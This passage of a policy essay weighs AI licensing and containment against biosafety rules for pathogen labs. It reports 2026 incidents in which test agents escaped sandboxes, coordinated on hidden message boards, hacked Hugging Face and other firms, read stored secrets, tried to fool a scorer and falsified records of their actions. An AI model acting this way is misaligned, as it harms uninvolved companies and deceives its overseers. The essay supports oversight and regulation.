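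Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company would keep a record of every job its chips ran, AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. No company has yet tested that estimate against a determined attempt to evade the rules.

A narrower rule might apply once AI does most of the research or greatly speeds it up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work AI performs. Tracking this would be useful, but AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If AI writes 90 percent of the code but researchers then wait weeks for experiments to finish, progress may hardly accelerate.

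METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to private data, but found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If experts with that much access cannot tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold, a prosecutor would struggle to prove it in court.

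A rule about specific practices would be easier to enforce. For instance, Amodei's proposed waiting period depends on whether a company has used a new model to help build the next one. An inspector can look for that in the company's records without having to judge how much the model helped.

### Naming the companies

Supporters of licensing reply that a regulator could name the companies it covers instead of setting a threshold. They argue that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money, so only a few companies can do it, and everyone in the industry knows who they are.

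The US Congress set a precedent after the 2008 financial crisis, when it let a council of regulators designate companies whose failure could endanger the economy. The council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, but a judge overturned the decision two years later, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost. An AI regulator would also have to justify its choices, but showing that a company is a leading developer would be much easier than predicting what its next model will do.

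This reply is fairly convincing for recursive self-improvement, because the greatest danger probably comes from the companies with the strongest models and the most chips, and a regulator would name those companies. The reply would fail if a newcomer found a far more efficient method, or if researchers took a named company's methods to one the regulator had not noticed.

Naming companies is a weaker answer to misuse, because the ability to help make a biological weapon remains dangerous after more advanced models appear. In the example above, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first went on sale in 2022, could perform that many operations in about three months. Many companies that no regulator would think of naming could rent a thousand of these chips.

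A list of companies stops working for a particular ability once a developer outside the list can build a model that has it. The regulator would have some warning. If tests showed that a listed company's model had a dangerous ability, officials would know roughly how much compute it took and could lower the compute threshold for everyone else before the ability became cheap to build. Each reduction would cover more small developers, and eventually the regulator would have more applications than it could properly judge.

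## Can an AI system be kept inside a facility?

Once a regulator has found a dangerous project, someone has to contain it. A BSL-4 laboratory can contain a virus because the virus has to leave physically, through a door, an air duct or an infected person. An AI model can get out if someone copies its weights and runs them elsewhere. It can also get out while its weights stay where they are, by using the internet to act on other people's computers, as happened several times in 2026.

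### A vial and a file

| Property | Pathogen sample | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Low for trained staff, but takes a laboratory and days of work | Almost nothing; takes minutes |
| What it needs to grow or run | Living cells, or a nutrient medium for most bacteria | Specialised chips and electricity |
| Counting and recall | Staff can count vials; nobody can recall an outbreak | A developer can log its own copies and switch them off, but cannot recall a stolen or published one |
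| How people notice a leak | A missing vial, a sick worker, an outbreak | Access logs, odd network traffic, a complaint from a victim |
| Whether it can seek a way out | No; it goes where air, fluids or people carry it | A stored file does nothing, but a running model can search for weaknesses |
| Whether outsiders must reach it | No; findings can leave without the microbe | Yes, if the developer wants to sell its services |

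Microbes, like AI models, can be copied. A technician can grow billions of bacteria from one stolen drop, so an inventory of vials can't show how much of a pathogen exists. But growing them takes equipment, training and time. An ordinary data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

A model is easier to stop than a microbe as long as its developer holds the only copies. Switching off the computers that run the model stops it everywhere at once, and no government can do that to a virus that has begun to spread.

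An AI system's ability to look for a way out is its most awkward property for anyone designing a facility. A model that is good at hacking can search the software around it for flaws, and its successor will probably find some that the first model missed. An inspector who certified a data centre for one model would therefore have to test it again for the next, whereas an air filter that stops Ebola today will still stop it in twenty years if someone maintains it.

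### Where the difference is smaller

Scientists can also store a virus as a file. The smallpox genome, public since the 1990s, is about 186,000 letters long, so as plain text it is some five million times smaller than a one-terabyte model. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues showed that scientists can rebuild a virus from such a file. Hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, they bought ten pieces of synthetic DNA for about $100,000 and turned them into live horsepox virus in roughly half a year. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but its genome is even longer than that of smallpox. When the team published its work in 2018, critics objected that it would help others remake smallpox.

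Guarding the last vials of smallpox therefore keeps the virus from a thief, but may not stop a skilled laboratory from making it. Evans's team were experts who had worked with related viruses for years. By contrast, someone with stolen model weights needs standard chips and software, and could have the model running within days.

The chips do impose a limit. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice two servers of eight. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the 16 chips cost about $35,000 a month, which a criminal gang could afford. Hundreds of agents working for days would probably need far more chips, and the company renting out the chips might notice. Cloud companies could therefore check their customers, much as some companies that make DNA check orders. Neither kind of check would stop a state with its own laboratories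 and data centres.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on containment comes from OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026. OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but the sandboxes could fetch software from a shared internal server that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* give most of the dates below.

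| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents on the shared server | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | By late May, an OpenAI team had seen both the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
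| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI opened a security investigation and began repairs |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it told Hugging Face and the public |

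The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one. They downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring. OpenAI's account describes no theft of model weights, and the models apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout.

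OpenAI let two outside groups investigate: METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

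No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked them to solve 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents took about four hours to find a way to get the answers by cheating. Then they read a research paper suggesting that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got each answer. Most of what they did next was an attempt to fool the scorer, and agents most often said they joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers, so the attack did not improve the agents' results.

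The agents broke into an uninvolved company for the sake of a test score. They were not trying to keep running outside OpenAI, and some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, so the incident was less like a prison break than some headlines suggested. But a facility has to withstand what a model does, whatever the reason.

OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face to connect the attack with its own agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The earlier delay is harder to excuse, because the agents had first reached the internet 46 days before the break-in and OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May and again in June. Those who led the response on 5 July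 did not understand how important the message board was, so they closed the hole they knew about and restarted the tests.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated the dangerous research model's weights and paused part of its training programme. It is moving risky work into more tightly sealed sandboxes and building its networks so that one compromised computer should not provide a route to the internet. It now requires automatic monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

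The monitoring rule looks the most valuable. OpenAI already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so it might do less well against a new kind of escape. Such monitors also depend on models writing down what they are really doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that some of the company's training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its intentions.

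No outsider has published a full check of these repairs. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly during one week. Their agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, doubts that stronger sandboxes will be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she called relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable six months later. She wants developers to find ways to train models that do not try to cheat, and she wants common rules that someone enforces.

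Anthropic has some experimental evidence for this. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that could reward cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several models that Anthropic sells. The result suggests that flawed exercises can produce this behaviour, but not that they caused all of it in July. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10 percent of its own training exercises that spring.

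Better training would add a protection that does not depend on the facility, as the weakened bacteria did under the recombinant DNA rules. NIH could set a numerical limit for those bacteria, but nobody can yet measure a model's tendency to break out nearly as precisely. OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, but a company running thousands of agents would still see some attacks.

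### Other developers had the same problem

The break-ins by Claude models had a simpler cause. An outside testing firm had left the internet connected by mistake, although Claude's instructions said there was no connection. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three organisations Claude entered had not noticed the break-in.

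In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the testing firm, Irregular, explained that the same fault had let a Meta model hack another company. One contractor's mistake therefore exposed outsiders to models from two developers. A licence that applied only to the developer's own buildings would not have covered it.

Google later revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests in May, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. OpenAI admitted that its agents had used a German wiki as another message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian health portal. The companies and outside researchers are reportedly examining tens of thousands of other incidents. These probably include both trivial misbehaviour and serious cases, so the total is weak evidence of how often models break into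 real systems.

Another reason the known cases may be only a small part of the total is that a company can go for months without learning that an agent has been in its network, whereas a laboratory worker who catches a disease eventually feels ill. Developers found several of these incidents only when they reviewed old records.

### Which laws applied

By July, the federal government had been paying close attention to GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawfare notes that OpenAI had delayed the model's release at the government's request. The request applied to the public release, but the internal tests went ahead.

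The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies poorly to the incident because it generally punishes people who deliberately enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued for negligence. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

The state AI laws deal with reporting, but they arguably did not require a report either. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, though only California's law was in force. Three of the four categories involve actual harm, such as injury or a catastrophe that kills people or costs more than $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI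 Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought every part of this fourth category was open to argument and the higher risk was the hardest part to establish. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, states flatly that none of the three laws would have applied.

The detailed reports, which came out after both July articles, strengthen the case for a duty to report. Greenblatt describes agents that falsified the record of their own actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators received. But most of this seems to have been practice for fooling the scorer, and the investigators rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people. A company could still have made a respectable legal argument for staying silent.

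California's law is weaker still on theft. A developer must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax must report it immediately, whether or not anyone is hurt. The biological rule makes much more sense, because a report is meant to let someone act before the harm happens.

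A California executive order has since directed officials to recommend a broader definition. LawAI proposes that developers report any theft of unreleased weights, any escape by a model from their controls and any cyberattack by a model, even if nobody is harmed. The proposal would also let the state demand records and testimony. The reporting duty would cover a developer's smaller models too, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model in the July incident exceeded California's compute threshold.

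European law came closer to requiring a report, and OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", but its definition of the term was written for finished products. The definition includes serious harm to property, which probably means physical property. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

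The larger dispute is over the Act's research exemption, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not specify what happens when a closed test accidentally becomes a real-world one. The Commission told the legal news service MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this gives companies too little legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that a research exemption can't still cover an agent operating in the real world.

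Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the law better. If the exemption protected escaped agents, a developer would have fewer duties for a dangerous model it kept to itself than for a safer one it sold. The Commission could also use a narrower argument. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack could bring the whole incident within the reporting duty, because the model went on sale two days before the agents entered Hugging Face. That argument would not help if every model involved were internal.

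### What a licence would have changed

The most useful licence condition would have been a duty to stop and report, like the one in the gain-of-function policy. If OpenAI had followed such a rule when its staff first saw agents on the internet, the tests would have stopped about six weeks before the break-in. Staff might still have failed to recognise what they saw. But the people who let the test continue on 27 June would have had to defend that decision to an official with no interest in finishing the test.

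Inspection before the tests would probably have helped less. OpenAI says it had tested and approved the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. An inspector with a checklist might also have approved it. A better inspection would have the model itself look for a way out, inside a second sandbox and under close supervision, as Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do. A model that recognised the inspection might not try its hardest, but any flaw it did find would need repair.

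A resident inspector could also have read the message board in June, though the volume of material makes inspection difficult. METR and Redwood's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to rely on AI agents to read them. One of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators do not believe that it misled them, but they cannot be sure. A regulator would need its own trustworthy tools and the legal right to choose what to examine.

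Hugging Face would have benefited most from stricter isolation. If the test network had had no physical link to the outside, as RAND's highest security level requires, the agents could not have reached another company over the internet, however many software flaws they found. They could still have attacked OpenAI's systems on the same network, so the passwords, monitoring tools and off switches would have to be somewhere the agents could not reach.

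### A government test that went wrong

A government could impose that isolation by running the facility itself, but state ownership does not guarantee it. AISI, the British government's testing body, ran the July exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security system detected unusual traffic.

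AISI then stopped every run within an hour of the alert, found no evidence of lasting harm, and published its mistakes within days. That was a much better response than OpenAI's, though AISI was dealing with one exercise rather than a vast training programme. Both organisations had left a connection open because it was useful for the work. A state-controlled facility would face the same temptation whenever a researcher wanted new software, outside data or a more realistic test.

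### Containing a model that has customers

The temptation to let a model out of the facility is much stronger once it is ready to sell. Scientists can study a BSL-4 virus without it ever leaving the building, and the world benefits from the resulting papers, tests and vaccines. But a model is useful mostly for answering questions and doing tasks for people outside, so a developer that seals it in loses the income that pays for its development.

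Customers can use a model without having its weights, so a secure facility could keep the weights inside while letting questions in and answers out. This protects against theft, especially if the connection is too slow to copy the weights out quickly. It protects much less against misuse or a model's own actions. An answer can contain a plan for an attack, and an agent that books flights or repairs software has to be able to act on other computers. To limit these risks, the facility would depend on the same filters and monitors as any commercial AI company.

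A developer can also share a model with approved partners without releasing it to the public. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April after the model broke out of a sandbox during a test and emailed a researcher to confirm its escape. Approved partners could still use it for defensive security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026). The select agent rules similarly allow a laboratory to send a pathogen only to another approved laboratory. Sharing a model this way limits who can misuse it, but each partner's network becomes another place from which the model can act.

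Restricting access also hurts defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first tried American models, but their safeguards blocked them from processing the attackers' code. As Bailey recounts, the company then turned to a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. A state facility that admitted only a few approved users would leave many other victims in the same position.

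Strict containment is therefore most practical while a developer is training a model and testing it for the first time. The model has no customers yet, and a delay of some weeks is a much smaller burden than a permanent ban on outside use. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the damage in July, so it could have kept that model on a sealed network without turning away customers. This would have slowed its researchers, who would have had to carry in and check every piece of software the agents needed.

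## Can others rebuild what one country restricts?

A perfectly sealed facility would stop leakage, the theft or escape of a copy of a model, but it would not stop another developer from training a different model with the same capabilities. If one country refused a licence for a dangerous model and a company abroad built an equivalent six months later, the refusal would have delayed the arrival of such a model by six months.

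### How rivals catch up

Methods spread easily. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Secrecy offers only limited protection. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, but did not explain the training in any detail. The following January the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, along with its method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the delay at 130 days. Even without the training details, rivals could see from OpenAI's release that the approach worked.

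Staff take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Both companies are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. A state laboratory could place tighter restrictions on its own staff, but not on researchers who had never worked there.

A rival can also learn from the finished product. In distillation, a developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This doesn't require access to the leading model's weights, so guarding them does not prevent it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

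American companies have since become better at blocking distillation. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said this was partly why the Chinese developer Z.AI missed a November date for its next flagship model. But Moonshot credits its own design work for the strength of its Kimi K3 model, and 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that the next version improved even though the blocks had tightened. Moonshot has an obvious interest in this account, but if distillation were the whole explanation, the better blocks should have hurt the company more than they apparently did.

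A licence could require developers to check who their customers are and to watch for bulk copying of answers. Keeping a model off the market would prevent distillation more reliably, because distilling a model requires access to it, but it would also prevent honest customers from using the model.

### How far behind the others are

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on one widely used index at launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while three strong models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53.

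Raschka measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no stronger open-weight model was released in the 29 days between. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American licensing law could have covered Ergo but not K3.1 Pro.

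Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Three months therefore looks like the low end, and none of these figures include the leading companies' unreleased models.

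The gap also varies between skills. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported American and British government test results for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A regulator should not take much comfort from that result now, because it predates K3.1 Pro by three months.

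### What a few months are worth

Suppose a company tests a new model in January and finds that it can break into the software many hospitals use. It plans to release the model in March, and open-weight models usually catch up four months after a release. A regulator who hears about the test in January has about six months to prepare, instead of the four left at the release.

Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, especially if they can use the new model to find them, as Anthropic's partners could with Mythos Preview. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers. But power companies may need years to replace old control equipment, and a new vaccine usually takes longer than six months. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time, and adds that users can easily get round the safeguards on open-weight models.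 Once someone publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous ability, the regulator can no longer keep that ability from anyone with enough chips to run the model.

Holding the American model back beyond March would delay rivals planning to distil it, but not those working independently. Licensing delays can also use up the lead that makes licensing useful. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model is about as long as K3.1 Pro's lag in early December. If American companies lost 90 days on each generation and their rivals lost none, the rivals could catch up after one generation.

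That calculation is too pessimistic, because research would continue during the wait and followers, who learn partly from the leader, would also slow down a little. But a licensing office that took a year to decide each application would almost certainly let someone else take the lead.

### Chips as a controlled material

The case for national control depends on AI needing advanced chips as well as methods, people and data. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Belfield compares this supply chain with the goods on an international control list for nuclear equipment. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making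 AI chips have only one to three.

Chips could therefore help a government enforce a licence. Chip sellers and cloud companies would report who held or rented large numbers of chips, and officials would compare the reports with the licences they had issued. A company with 20,000 chips and no licence would have to explain what it was using them for. Belfield also describes an automatic check, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets.

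A country can also use chips to extend its influence abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US rule. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China or a few other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That many chips could perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year. Linked data centres count as one. Those already above the limit have until mid-February to get a licence. Because buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,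 Brazil and Thailand might pass chips on, the rule also requires licences for shipments to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

The rule could slow Moonshot's releases considerably. The company releases a major model about every six months, and people familiar with it told The Business Times that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. With yearly releases, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average gap to the frontier would then widen by about three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

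The rule is poorly targeted as support for a safety licence, though, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters. A careful Chinese developer gets no credit, and a reckless developer in most other countries faces no limit. The rule also formally removes an export control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in its last days and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government had made it easier to sell China Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

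### What weakens chip controls

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Even with only 10,000 H100s in one place, a company could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, in about ten months. It would also need chips for failed experiments and for its customers, so not every buyer of smuggled chips could build a frontier model. But a determined developer could still get enough chips to build one even if controls leak only a few percent of the world's supply.

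Developers can also spread training over several sites. The chips in a training run normally exchange updates constantly, so they need very fast connections. In 2023 Google DeepMind described a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their changes only every few hundred steps. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a small model on computers across three continents. That run took fewer than 10^23 operations, far below frontier scale. Regulators could sensibly count linked data centres as one, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

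More efficient methods weaken chip controls the most in the long run, because each year a given ability needs fewer chips. Z.AI reports that its latest model, with 750 billion weights, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Belfield wrote in 2024 that frontier training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, but conceded that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for controlling chips. Both algorithms and distributed training have advanced since. China is also developing its own chips, and every American restriction gives it another reason to buy them. Chip controls can probably lengthen the gap by months, and perhaps by a year or two, but they can't keep a known ability out of reach permanently.

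### High-containment laboratories around the world

Biology has had the same problem for decades. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project, led by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating and 18 were being built or planned. China's first BSL-4 laboratory, in Wuhan, opened with French help. In 2021 the project found that only about a quarter of the countries with such laboratories scored highly for biosafety and security.

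Biosafety rules differ between countries. Shi Zhengli, who led the coronavirus research in Wuhan, told *Science* in 2020 that her team had worked at BSL-2 and BSL-3. Ralph Baric's laboratory in North Carolina did similar work on bat coronaviruses at BSL-3. A scientist discouraged by one country's rules may find a collaborator in a country with weaker ones.

No international body routinely inspects these laboratories. WHO teams visit the two that hold smallpox, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

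American rules still reduce the chance of an accident or theft at an American laboratory. If a country had half the world's risky laboratories and cut their accident rate by 80 percent, the global rate would fall by 40 percent, as long as the work did not move elsewhere. National rules should at first achieve more for AI than for pathogens, because most of the leading AI developers are in one country, but they would achieve less as other countries caught up.

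### Acting alone or acting first

Some people argue that national control is pointless without an international agreement, because a catastrophe would cross borders. A country that stopped its own developers would lose its lead and still face the danger, possibly from a less careful developer. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason.

Others see national control as the first step towards an international agreement. A government can hardly ask other countries to accept inspectors if it has none of its own, and it needs a working definition of dangerous AI before it can write one into a treaty. Amodei, who also shares this view, wants both American legislation and safety talks with China, and welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

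The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on how much delay a rule imposes. Security requirements and a few weeks of testing are worth having even if no other country adopts them, since they guard against accidents at home and reduce the country's lead only slightly. Unless other countries joined, a permanent ban or a single state site that released almost nothing would mainly change who built the dangerous model.

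Most plans for an international inspectorate borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield proposes an AI agency that would begin with shared tests of frontier models, then check national regulators, and eventually inspect data centres. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips, and a registry would track each chip by a unique number. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2023, in which an international body would certify countries instead of companies and members would refuse to trade AI products with non-members. The exclusive laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would go further by replacing national projects.

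The nuclear model has limits. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the agency's inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. A data centre is easier to disguise than a uranium plant because thousands of ordinary businesses run one. Gibbons cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an inspection would come too late to stop others from copying them.

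Such an agency would also depend on a bargain in which countries accept inspection in exchange for chips. The November rule offers China no such bargain, because it applies according to where a company is based, regardless of how the company handles its models. Amodei wants the United States to hold firm on export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. That may be the right order, since China has more reason to negotiate while it is short of chips. But an American government would eventually have to say what China could do to get them.

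## Are governments fit to run or police this work?

Governments have run laboratories for dangerous pathogens since before the Second World War, and for several decades they have also inspected those run by others. Running a laboratory takes maintenance, training and steady funding, while policing one takes inspectors who understand the work and are free to stop it. A government that controlled an AI facility would have to do both, but under a licensing law it would only have to do the policing.

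### Accidents at state laboratories

| Site and date | What escaped | Likely cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Anthrax spores from a military plant | A missing filter on an exhaust pipe | At least 66 deaths |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus | Leaking drains | Infections on eight farms; losses of about £150 million |
| CDC, Atlanta, 2014 | Live anthrax, sent to less secure laboratories | An inadequate method of killing the bacteria | About 80 staff possibly exposed; no illness |
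| Dugway, Utah, found in 2015 | Live anthrax, shipped as dead | Ineffective radiation treatment and weak tests | Nearly 200 laboratories received samples; no illness |

In April 1979 people near the Sverdlovsk plant began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been in early April and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it.

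Both American accidents involved bacteria that staff believed they had killed. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory treated anthrax with acid, checked for growth after only 24 hours, and sent samples to colleagues whose laboratories were not equipped to handle live anthrax. About a week later someone noticed bacteria growing on the original test plates.

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground tried to kill its bacteria with radiation instead. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live bacteria from a sample that Dugway had labelled dead. The Pentagon then tested 33 batches from Dugway's stock and found live spores in 17. Dugway had been shipping such material for more than a decade, and its checks were too weak to detect the surviving spores.

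The failures were in upkeep and routine, so a better building would not have prevented most of them. A government could pay for an excellent AI facility and still neglect its upkeep and routines.

### Did private and university laboratories do better?

Pirbright is hard to count as a purely public failure. The site belonged to a publicly funded institute, but a private vaccine company, Merial, grew the virus there in batches of thousands of litres. Investigators thought Merial's waste was the likelier source, because the institute was using tiny amounts. The virus probably escaped through the site's old drains. The people responsible had known for years that the drains needed work, but had not agreed who should pay for it.

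Companies and universities have also had serious accidents. In 2014 a GlaxoSmithKline factory in Belgium released 45 litres of liquid containing live polio virus into the sewage system. At Texas A&M University, a worker caught brucellosis in 2006 and the university did not report it. The CDC found out the following year, after a campaign group obtained the records, and suspended the university's work with select agents. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

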